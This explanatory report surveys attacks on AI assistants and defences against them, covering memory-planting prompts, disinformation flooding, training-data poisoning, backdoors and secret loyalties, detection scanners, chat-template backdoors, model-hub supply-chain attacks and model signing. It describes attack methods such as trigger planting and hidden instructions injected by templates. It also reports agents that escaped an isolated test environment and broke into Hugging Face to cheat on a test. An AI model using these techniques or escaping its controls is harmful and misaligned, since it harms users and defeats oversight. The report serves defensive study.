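Pages and posts affect an answer only while the model is reading them. But many assistants keep notes about a user, such as a preferred format or a current project, and consult them in later conversations. Anyone who can get a line into those notes can influence every relevant answer that follows.

Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses trying to steer the AI assistants of people who visited their websites. The sites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold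 security products. Free tools produce the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a business into "AI memory".

These figures count attempts, whether or not they altered an assistant's memory. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour seen earlier. The method is still difficult to defend against because the planted instruction arrives as the user's own request. Labels that separate the user's words from a web page's don't help when the user has unknowingly submitted the attacker's words.

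So far the purpose appears to be marketing, but Microsoft points out that the same technique would work for news. If an assistant had a stored note saying that one outlet was the most reliable, it would keep favouring that outlet's stories, and the user would mistake the result for a balanced summary.

### Where persuasion ends

Political actors are already writing for chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, drawing on reporting by *The Guardian*, describes a website in the name of a supposedly American think tank. It published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports within two days. An advertising firm had built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. According to *The Guardian*, the site was meant to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The amount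 of text published does not show whether it changed chatbots' answers.

Individual politicians are targets too. According to The Decoder, six of ten chatbots in a NewsGuard test repeated as fact a fabricated story from the Pravda network about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. A candidate for a minor office would be easier to smear or flatter, because few reliable pages about them exist.

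Some of this steering is legitimate. A candidate who publishes a one-sided account of her record under her own name is persuading voters. If she also arranges the page so that chatbots find it easily, she is practising "generative engine optimization", which is much like what businesses have long done for search engines. Concealment is the most workable place to draw the line. Optimisation becomes manipulation when users would discount the answer if they knew who had written the pages behind it, or that one of the pages contained a command. By that test, the fake think tank counts as manipulation even if every sentence it published was accurate. So do the "Summarize with AI" buttons, although real companies made them. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, publishes under its own name, so the problem with a chatbot relying on it is the choice of source, not a hidden author.

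Only some manipulation is tampering in the strict sense. An injected command or a planted memory changes the model's instructions without permission. Flooding doesn't change anything that belongs to the operator, so the model's files, system prompt and machine could all pass inspection even when the answer is false.

### Which defences work?

Chatbot companies can rank reliable sources higher or block bad ones, but blocking by address is easy to evade. NewsGuard notes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that its stories also appear on the sites it copies. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. Even that block may have been partial or temporary, since almost all the Pravda citations that the *Misinformation Review* team collected in late April came from Copilot.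 Exposing the network may also have raised its ranking. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that search engines rank a page higher when others link to it, even in articles that denounce it.

Adding good pages may work better than removing bad ones. Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data can greatly improve models' answers, according to NPR. A chatbot can also decline to answer when its sources are poor. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing no longer produced AI summaries for them. A simpler option for a benefits agency is to let its chatbot retrieve only the agency's own manual. Flooding the web then wouldn't change what the chatbot retrieves, so an attacker would have to alter the manual.

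Developers mostly rely on more training to help models separate instructions from data. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses and train its models to resist them. The falling success rates of attacks suggest that such efforts help. But a success rate of zero covers only the attacks tested, and Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers adapted their methods and beat defences that had reported that rate. Operators therefore also limit the damage outside the model, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments or outgoing messages. This does little for a chatbot that only gives answers, because a false answer does harm when someone reads it.

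Memory is easier to protect, at least in principle. Microsoft advises users to review what their assistant has stored and delete anything they don't recognise, but few people are likely to do that regularly. An assistant could instead ask for confirmation before storing anything from a request that a link filled in, which would add one click for honest users.

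## Can a model be corrupted during training, and would anyone notice?

Pages that a chatbot finds by searching today may become training material for a later model. Planted text can then change that model's weights, and its influence lasts after the page is gone. A company can quickly drop a bad website from its search results, but it has no simple way to remove what a trained model has learned from that site.

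### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

In the first round of training, the model reads a passage and predicts each next word. The training software compares each prediction with the word that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely next time. It does this billions of times and makes the same kind of adjustment whether the passage is true, false or malicious.

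Suppose an attacker has planted passages in the training data in which an unusual phrase, the trigger, always comes just before the text the attacker wants the model to produce. At the first of these passages, the model predicts something ordinary after the trigger, so the training software adjusts the weights to make the attacker's text more likely. Each further example moves the weights the same way. Ordinary passages move them in many other directions, but hardly any contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model that something else should follow it. After enough examples, the model has learned to produce the attacker's text only when the trigger is present, and its other answers stay much as they would have been.

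Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in a similar way, so poisoned examples can create a backdoor there too. The two rounds differ mainly in who can supply the examples. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider can contribute to the first round just by publishing text on the web, but can't know whether it will pass the developer's filters. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs to be an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Outsiders have at least one way to influence fine-tuning, because some developers train models on users' ratings, and a group of users could keep giving high ratings to the answers it wants to spread.

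### How many documents does it take?

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be fairly safe, because even a tiny share of their training data is an enormous amount of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

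The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They trained every combination three times and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, which made 72 models.

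The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size did so, while 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-weight model. The attack worked about equally well on the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

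The same pattern held for other behaviours in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened this backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in assistants that use software tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in that study, the model began to misbehave even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

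This is strong evidence that clean data does not dilute a simple backdoor, but not that 250 documents could make a chatbot lie about an election. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a model could learn, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could install a complex policy in a leading model. Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors planted in the first round of training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, though further training on clean text did weaken the English-to-German backdoor.

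### From gibberish to political slant

Two studies from 2026 address these gaps, and their results point in different directions.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a stranger's comment on a web page is to end up in a model's training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. They then simulated planted comments, without posting any on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters of an openly documented training set. About 72 per cent of the comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an attacker about a 0.13 per cent chance of success per page. To get 250 documents into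 the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting software. Companies that don't publish their filters may block more or fewer of these comments.

The team then trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. Like a political slant, the preference was meant to show whenever the subject came up. When this poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent, so nearly all of the slant had gone. The smallest models kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest less than 15 per cent.

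Backdoors seem to last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the first round of training, then used only clean data to turn their models into assistants that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the models respond to a trigger by issuing a command that would run the attacker's software. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-weight model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of prompts. For models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights, the figures were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. A rarer trigger, hidden in material that the assistant read, worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts for the largest model. These rates are higher than they would be for a single try, but a real attacker may also get many chances.

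That experiment used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the text, which is far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on what they want the model to learn.

Other training data probably counteracted the slant more than the backdoor, which would explain why only the slant faded. The model reads a lot of other text about aircraft that dilutes a slant towards Boeing, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer comparable questions evenly. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor. *Layer of Truth* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It describes further training on text that partly contradicted facts the model had already learned. When a tenth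 of the text was false, the model came to favour the false version of 5 to 9 per cent of those facts, and when half was false, 27 to 33 per cent.

An outsider would therefore find it easier to plant a trigger than to shift a model's general outlook. None of these experiments tested the case most relevant to elections, a slant that appears only when a question mentions a particular person. Few documents mention a little-known candidate, so planted documents about one might face almost as little competing text as documents containing an artificial trigger.

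There is one reported case outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so it is partly the attacker's own description. The case concerns restrictions on what users can ask for, and does not show that anyone has planted a political falsehood this way.

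### Secret loyalties

Besides political slants and simple backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne warn of secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one party, such as a government, a company or its chief executive, across many situations. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work out for itself how to help that party and would need no trigger. For example, a briefing assistant might play down one country's military strength by omitting different facts in every report. Banerjee and Aarne think models cannot yet do this but may soon be able to.

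Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a much simpler version by fine-tuning three open-weight models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5 per cent of those that named the politician but did not meet it, and at most 1 per cent of those that involved a different politician.

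This loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations, while a backdoor that gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. An outsider is unlikely to get that much matching material into a company's private fine-tuning data. For now, the executives and engineers who run the training, whom Banerjee and Aarne already consider a risk, are best placed to plant such a loyalty.

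### Four lines of defence

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence and consider all of them significantly underdeveloped. The first is infrastructure security, meaning strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to detect disloyal insiders. This defence can stop an attack before it changes anything. It is also the only one that directly addresses an insider who replaces the finished weights with a poisoned set. Signed model files are useful against that kind of attack.

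Data auditing means filtering training data for poison and recording where the data came from. Lamerton and Roger got encouraging results from a simple version, in which a small commercial model rated 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but an investigation can start from a single suspicious example. But the poison in this test encouraged political violence, and a false sentence about food stamps would stand out much less. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that some poisoned fine-tuning data, designed to make a model warmer towards a chosen political target, can get through filtering.

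Model auditing examines the finished model, either by questioning it or by analysing its weights. The last defence, which Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, assumes that a developer may never be certain its model is sound. Software monitors the model while it works and blocks harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues also favour this approach, because their backdoor has to issue a command, and software can inspect a command before the computer runs it. This approach is less useful to a benefits agency whose chatbot only answers questions, because the software would need the correct answer about a cash gift in order to block a false one.

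Banerjee and Aarne expect the market alone to invest too little. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private specialists try to poison leading models. They also recommend voluntary NIST standards, a centre where developers and security agencies would share information about threats, and new research programmes.

### Side effect or plan?

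A model can react to a particular word even if nobody planted a trigger. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike describes testing the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location, to the requests. Without these details, 19 per cent of the model's programs had serious security flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

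CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to about eight extra flawed programs per hundred. The result rests on 250 responses, and CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, so the most striking figure probably overstates the effect somewhat. Another AI model rated the code's security, and its ratings matched a human expert's about 91 per cent of the time. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because several of the details that lowered quality were politically sensitive for the Chinese government. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly built a website for Uyghurs with severe security flaws, and one version left the administrator's page open to anyone. A football fan club's website had far milder flaws.

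CrowdStrike considers deliberate sabotage unlikely, although an attempt to sabotage software for Tibetan organisations might have produced much the same results. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and that association could have affected the code it wrote. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere, when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made a model worse in general. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

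The model's refusals look more deliberate. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. This behaviour must come from the weights, because CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter. But a developer that trains its own model to comply with its country's law has not tampered with it, even if foreign customers object.

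More testing of the same kind cannot settle such questions, because it shows only what a model does. Writing about backdoors in general, Microsoft notes that either an attack or an innocent failure in development could make a model behave differently under specific conditions. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the training data and a record of who chose it.

### What mathematics says about detection

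In some cases no practical test can find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm delivers the model but keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly change any application to reverse the model's decision. The change might affect only the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one that an honest firm would have trained. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

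One of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can do no more than submit inputs and see the outputs. The firm builds a hidden check for a digital signature into the model and can then use its key to "sign" an application by changing it slightly. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree.

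In the other result, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The firm trains the model properly on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, those built on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. It does not cover a large language model trained in the usual way. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

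Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. A firm could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure and chose its random numbers fairly. That would cost much more than the training itself, and it works poorly when the customer is paying for the firm's expertise as well as its computers. The bank could instead add random noise to each application to drown out the hidden signal, but this is reliable only if the bank knows how large the signal can be. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. The theorem does not rule out detectors for cruder backdoors, which make up most of those researchers have studied.

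*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the same number of examples could run the same training and recover the rule that defines the trigger. The attacker therefore could not plant a rule that is too difficult for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor as well as inputs that don't, and an agency checking a new model has no examples that set it off. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger is a different problem from detecting whether one exists.

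The proof does not apply when an attacker can edit the weights directly. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed 0.019 per cent of the weights in a large open-weight model. With the trigger, the altered model complied with 48 per cent of the harmful requests in one test and 64 per cent in another. Without it, the model complied with less than 1 per cent. Some detectors also fail when the attacker controls the final weights and can adjust them to evade the test.

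### Searching for a planted objective

Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find the planted loyalty by questioning the model. They used five techniques. Some were direct, such as asking the model about its loyalties, and others started a reply or a private note for the model to finish. They also ran an automated auditor that invents scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model. The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing which politician the model favoured and what activated the loyalty.

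The five techniques never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When the auditor did know the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts, and many still failed every time. Each of these rates comes from only 30 attempts, so small differences between them mean little.

When the automated auditor had full information, it elicited the loyal behaviour from the three main models in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before anyone had given it a loyalty. A suspicious transcript is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with a clean model's, because an auditor who pushes hard enough towards a suspected behaviour may see it in a clean model too.

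Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings have done better. Lamerton and Roger describe experiments by Marks and colleagues in which one group trained models with hidden objectives and other groups, with different levels of access, tried to discover them. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but methods that break the model's internal activity into recognisable features sometimes recovered the hidden objectives. Other researchers have detected backdoors with simple statistical tests on that activity, though it is unclear whether these tests would work on a model trained to defeat them. An agency that rents a closed model usually cannot examine its internal activity, so it has to rely on the developer's own audit.

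### The scanners of 2026

Several groups have tried to automate the search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies partly on the fact that a backdoored model may have memorised some of the poisoned text, so the trigger may appear if the model writes freely for long enough. It also looks for abnormal patterns in how the model weighs the words in its input, but it offers no formal guarantee. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner needs the model's weights and cannot repair a model it flags, so the main option is to discard the model.

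Memorisation is less useful for finding a backdoor when the trigger is a subject or an attitude rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A model's loyalty to a politician would probably be just as hard to find this way.

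Another approach needs no access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's output back to it repeatedly until a trigger turns up. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.83 per cent for repeating the same prompt. On clean models, the loop gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, and repeating the prompt gave none in 1,200. A tester would run many rounds, however. If every clean model produced false alarms at the loop's average rate, about 29 per cent of them would produce at least one in 200 rounds. Both false alarms came from the same model, so some models may be much more prone to them than others.

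Three studies from November 2026 examine model weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes giving a language model a one-page summary of how an update had changed another model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85 per cent) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 per cent). In every correct detection, it described what the backdoor did, which was to replace one web address with another. But when told that the replacement was intentional, it flagged only one of the 47. The weights can reveal what changed, but other information is needed to determine whether anyone authorised the change.

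The false-alarm rate can also depend on which clean models the researchers choose. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned more slowly than the others. After the researchers corrected for the slower learning, it flagged none of the six, but for one family of models the alarm threshold was based on a single clean example. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly identified all three backdoored models in its test, but it also marked all five clean ones as "suspicious".

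### What a clean result is worth

An ordinary accuracy test is almost useless for detecting backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, which had 4 billion weights, averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of responses. If an agency's chatbot passes a test on benefit rules, the agency can conclude only that the chatbot answers such questions well under test conditions.

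How informative a scan is depends on how common backdoors are. If one in 1,000 models an agency might download has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 85 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2.2 per cent of clean ones, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor to about one in 6,500. An alarm raises it only to about one in 27, so the agency would need a second kind of evidence before accusing anyone.

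These figures hold only if the backdoor resembles those used to test the scanner. Attackers can also obtain published scanners, try several backdoors and release only a model that passes. A clean result is therefore no evidence against this kind of attack. The 85 per cent figure comes from comparing a model before and after an update, so the agency would need a copy of the earlier version and some reason to trust it.

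The agency has an advantage over a general auditor because it knows what its chatbot is for. It can guess which triggers an attacker would be likely to plant, and test them. California has 58 counties, so asking 100 standard questions about each would take 5,800 queries, and any county with unusually poor answers would stand out. This would probably expose a backdoor that responds to the name of one county and changes one of those 100 answers. It would miss a backdoor that also requires an odd phrase, or one that only affects questions outside the 100.

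A clean result justifies believing only that the model probably lacks the kinds of backdoor the agency tested for, on the sorts of questions it asked. To conclude that nobody has corrupted the model, the agency has to rely on information about who trained it, what data they used and who could change the weights before the agency received them.

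## How can a user know that a model's files are the ones its maker released?

Suppose the benefits agency wants to run an open-weight model on its own server and has good reason to trust the company that trained it. That trust is useful only if the files that reach the server are the ones the company released.

The company usually uploads its model to a public hub. The largest is Hugging Face, where each model's name consists of an account and a title. The upload includes the weights, several configuration files and a chat template, which is a small script that puts each conversation into the format the model learned in training. The full-precision weights are often too large for an agency's hardware, so the agency may prefer a compressed copy, which usually comes from a volunteer with a different account. The agency's software requests the copy by name, downloads it and loads it into memory.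 An attacker can interfere at each of these steps.

### Altered weights, reused names and harmful code

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how hard it can be to detect an altered model. It took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited the weights so that the model identified Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The editing method changes the part of a model that seems to hold one fact, without retraining the model. On a standard test, the altered model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's. Mithril called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h" in the research group's name.

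A careful user might have spotted the missing letter, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to publish a replacement under exactly the right name. When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the old title. Software that still requested the old name would then download the new model. Some organisations had moved their models to another account before deleting the first. Hugging Face redirected requests to the new location, so users noticed nothing, but the redirect stopped working as soon as somebody else registered the old name.

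Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues included models from deleted accounts. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that, on both services, gave them access to the machine running the model. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. Google has scanned its catalogue daily for such models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. An agency that picks a model from a cloud catalogue may not realise that it came from Hugging Face.

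Unit 42's models could take over a machine because some model files can contain programs. Many older ones use pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a file is opened. That code can steal passwords or change the system prompt and the weights on the server. In February 2024, researchers reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that carried such code (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this danger because they hold only numbers and labels.

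Lookalike uploads still fool people. In 2026 somebody published a fake repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and infosecge, a small security site, advised anyone who had run the repository's files to wipe the machine and change every password. An organisation's own uploads can also be at risk. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's programming kit for Vertex AI that let an attacker hijack a model during upload by claiming the customer's storage location in advance.

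### A backdoor in the chat template

A language model receives a conversation as one piece of text. The chat template assembles that text from the system prompt, the user's question and any earlier replies, and inserts markers to show where each begins. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights, and the template runs every time someone asks a question. Because the template is a program, it can also check what the user wrote and insert additional text.

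In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into a model's chat template without changing the weights. Their altered templates checked the user's message for an ordinary phrase, such as "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the template added a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt, telling the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Otherwise, the template produced the same text as the original. The change took fewer than ten lines in scripts that can run to hundreds.

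The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or the altered template, each with and without the phrase. With the original template and no phrase, the models answered an average of 89.6 per cent correctly. With the altered template and the phrase, the average was 14.8 per cent. One Llama model with 70 billion weights fell to 0.2 per cent, while the Qwen family did best at 25.3 per cent. The phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 points on average.

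The wrong answers were believable. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted his son to become, a model with the original template correctly answered a priest, but with the backdoor active it answered a doctor.

Another version of the backdoor made models include a web address chosen by the attacker. It succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the address was visible and 81 per cent when it was hidden in the formatting. No model produced the address without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests on three models in four popular programs for running models, and the success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that sort text into categories, so the method isn't limited to chatbots.

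An attacker targeting the benefits agency could use "cash gift" as the trigger. The woman with the $200 would then activate the backdoor by asking her question. The weights and the agency's system prompt would be unchanged, and an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the backdoor unless its questions contained the phrase. Defences against prompt injection don't help much, because they mostly inspect the user's message or retrieved pages, and here the instruction comes from the template. Fogel and colleagues found that one defence cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83 to 36 per cent, but it also stopped the model from completing any legitimate task.

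Models that act on a user's behalf can do more damage. In one demonstration, the wording of an ordinary payment form triggered a shopping assistant to send the buyer's card details to the researchers' server. This happened in all four trials that reached the form, and the assistant then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that didn't reach the form.

Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files. The scans look for malicious software and unsafe file formats, and the templates contained neither. Before publishing, Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, but neither committed to fixing it.

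These results are strong evidence that the attack works once someone has installed an altered file, but they don't indicate whether anyone has done this outside a test. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, calls the number of altered templates in circulation an open question. Pillar also sells protection against altered templates.

A template is much easier to inspect than weights because people can read it. The agency can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it with the one the maker published. This works less well for organisations that customise their templates, since legitimate changes also show up as differences. Automated scanners can look for suspicious patterns, but attackers can disguise their code. Human review may be practical, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct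 templates. A small team could read them all and then check new ones as they arrived, and any disguised code they found would itself be a warning sign.

The scripts and settings files around a model need the same attention. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the answers of 15 deployed systems by altering only these files. They argue that organisations routinely verify weights but leave the surrounding text files weakly protected.

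### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the attacks so far, Hugging Face delivered exactly the files that someone had uploaded. An intruder inside Hugging Face's systems could replace a genuine model under its real name. AI agents run by OpenAI got into those systems in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. The tests took place in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the isolation, which the company had not intended. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had worked out that its site might host the solutions to their test and were trying to cheat.

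Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the main findings of Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents first took over a machine elsewhere on the internet and worked from there. They got into Hugging Face through datasets that made its processing software reveal secrets and run their code. They then collected passwords and keys and moved through the internal network.

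Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). The company also checked its own published software and found it clean. Its fuller account later that month said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with the test.

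This is fairly good evidence. Outside forensic specialists helped with the investigation, and Hugging Face published far more than it had to. Its report ran to 23 pages when OpenAI had released only seven bullet points, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The agents were apparently looking for test solutions, so they had little reason to change anyone's model.

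Still, the company was reporting on its own systems, from the actions it could recover. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents reached a small number of code repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of keys and credentials, but the agents read one store that held 136 keys. The company found no unauthorised change in any software it released. An intruder who wanted to alter models might have used the same access differently.

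Users who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could download the model again after the break-in and compare the hashes, without relying on Hugging Face's logs. Few people are likely to have recorded one. A signature from the model's maker would let everyone make the same independent check, including those who first downloaded the model later.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the main specification for signing models. The maker's software calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, which the maker signs with a private key. The manifest and signature go into a small separate bundle, so signing leaves the model's files unchanged.

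Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature with the maker's public key. It then recalculates the hash of every file and compares the results with the manifest. Changing even a single weight or one line of a template causes a hash mismatch, and rewriting the manifest to fit the altered files makes the signature invalid. Because the files are signed as a set, the check also detects a mixture of genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old settings file.

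The user also needs to know whose public key it is. The specification allows a company to use certificates from its existing security system, issue its own, or use Sigstore, a free service that lets a signer log in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate valid for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which calls the company the first major model hub to do so. The document's examples include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but the user still relies on NVIDIA to have obtained an unaltered model from Meta.

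NVIDIA instructs users to download the public certificate from its website. If attackers took over that site, they could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. The agency would do better to get the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel, and keep it.

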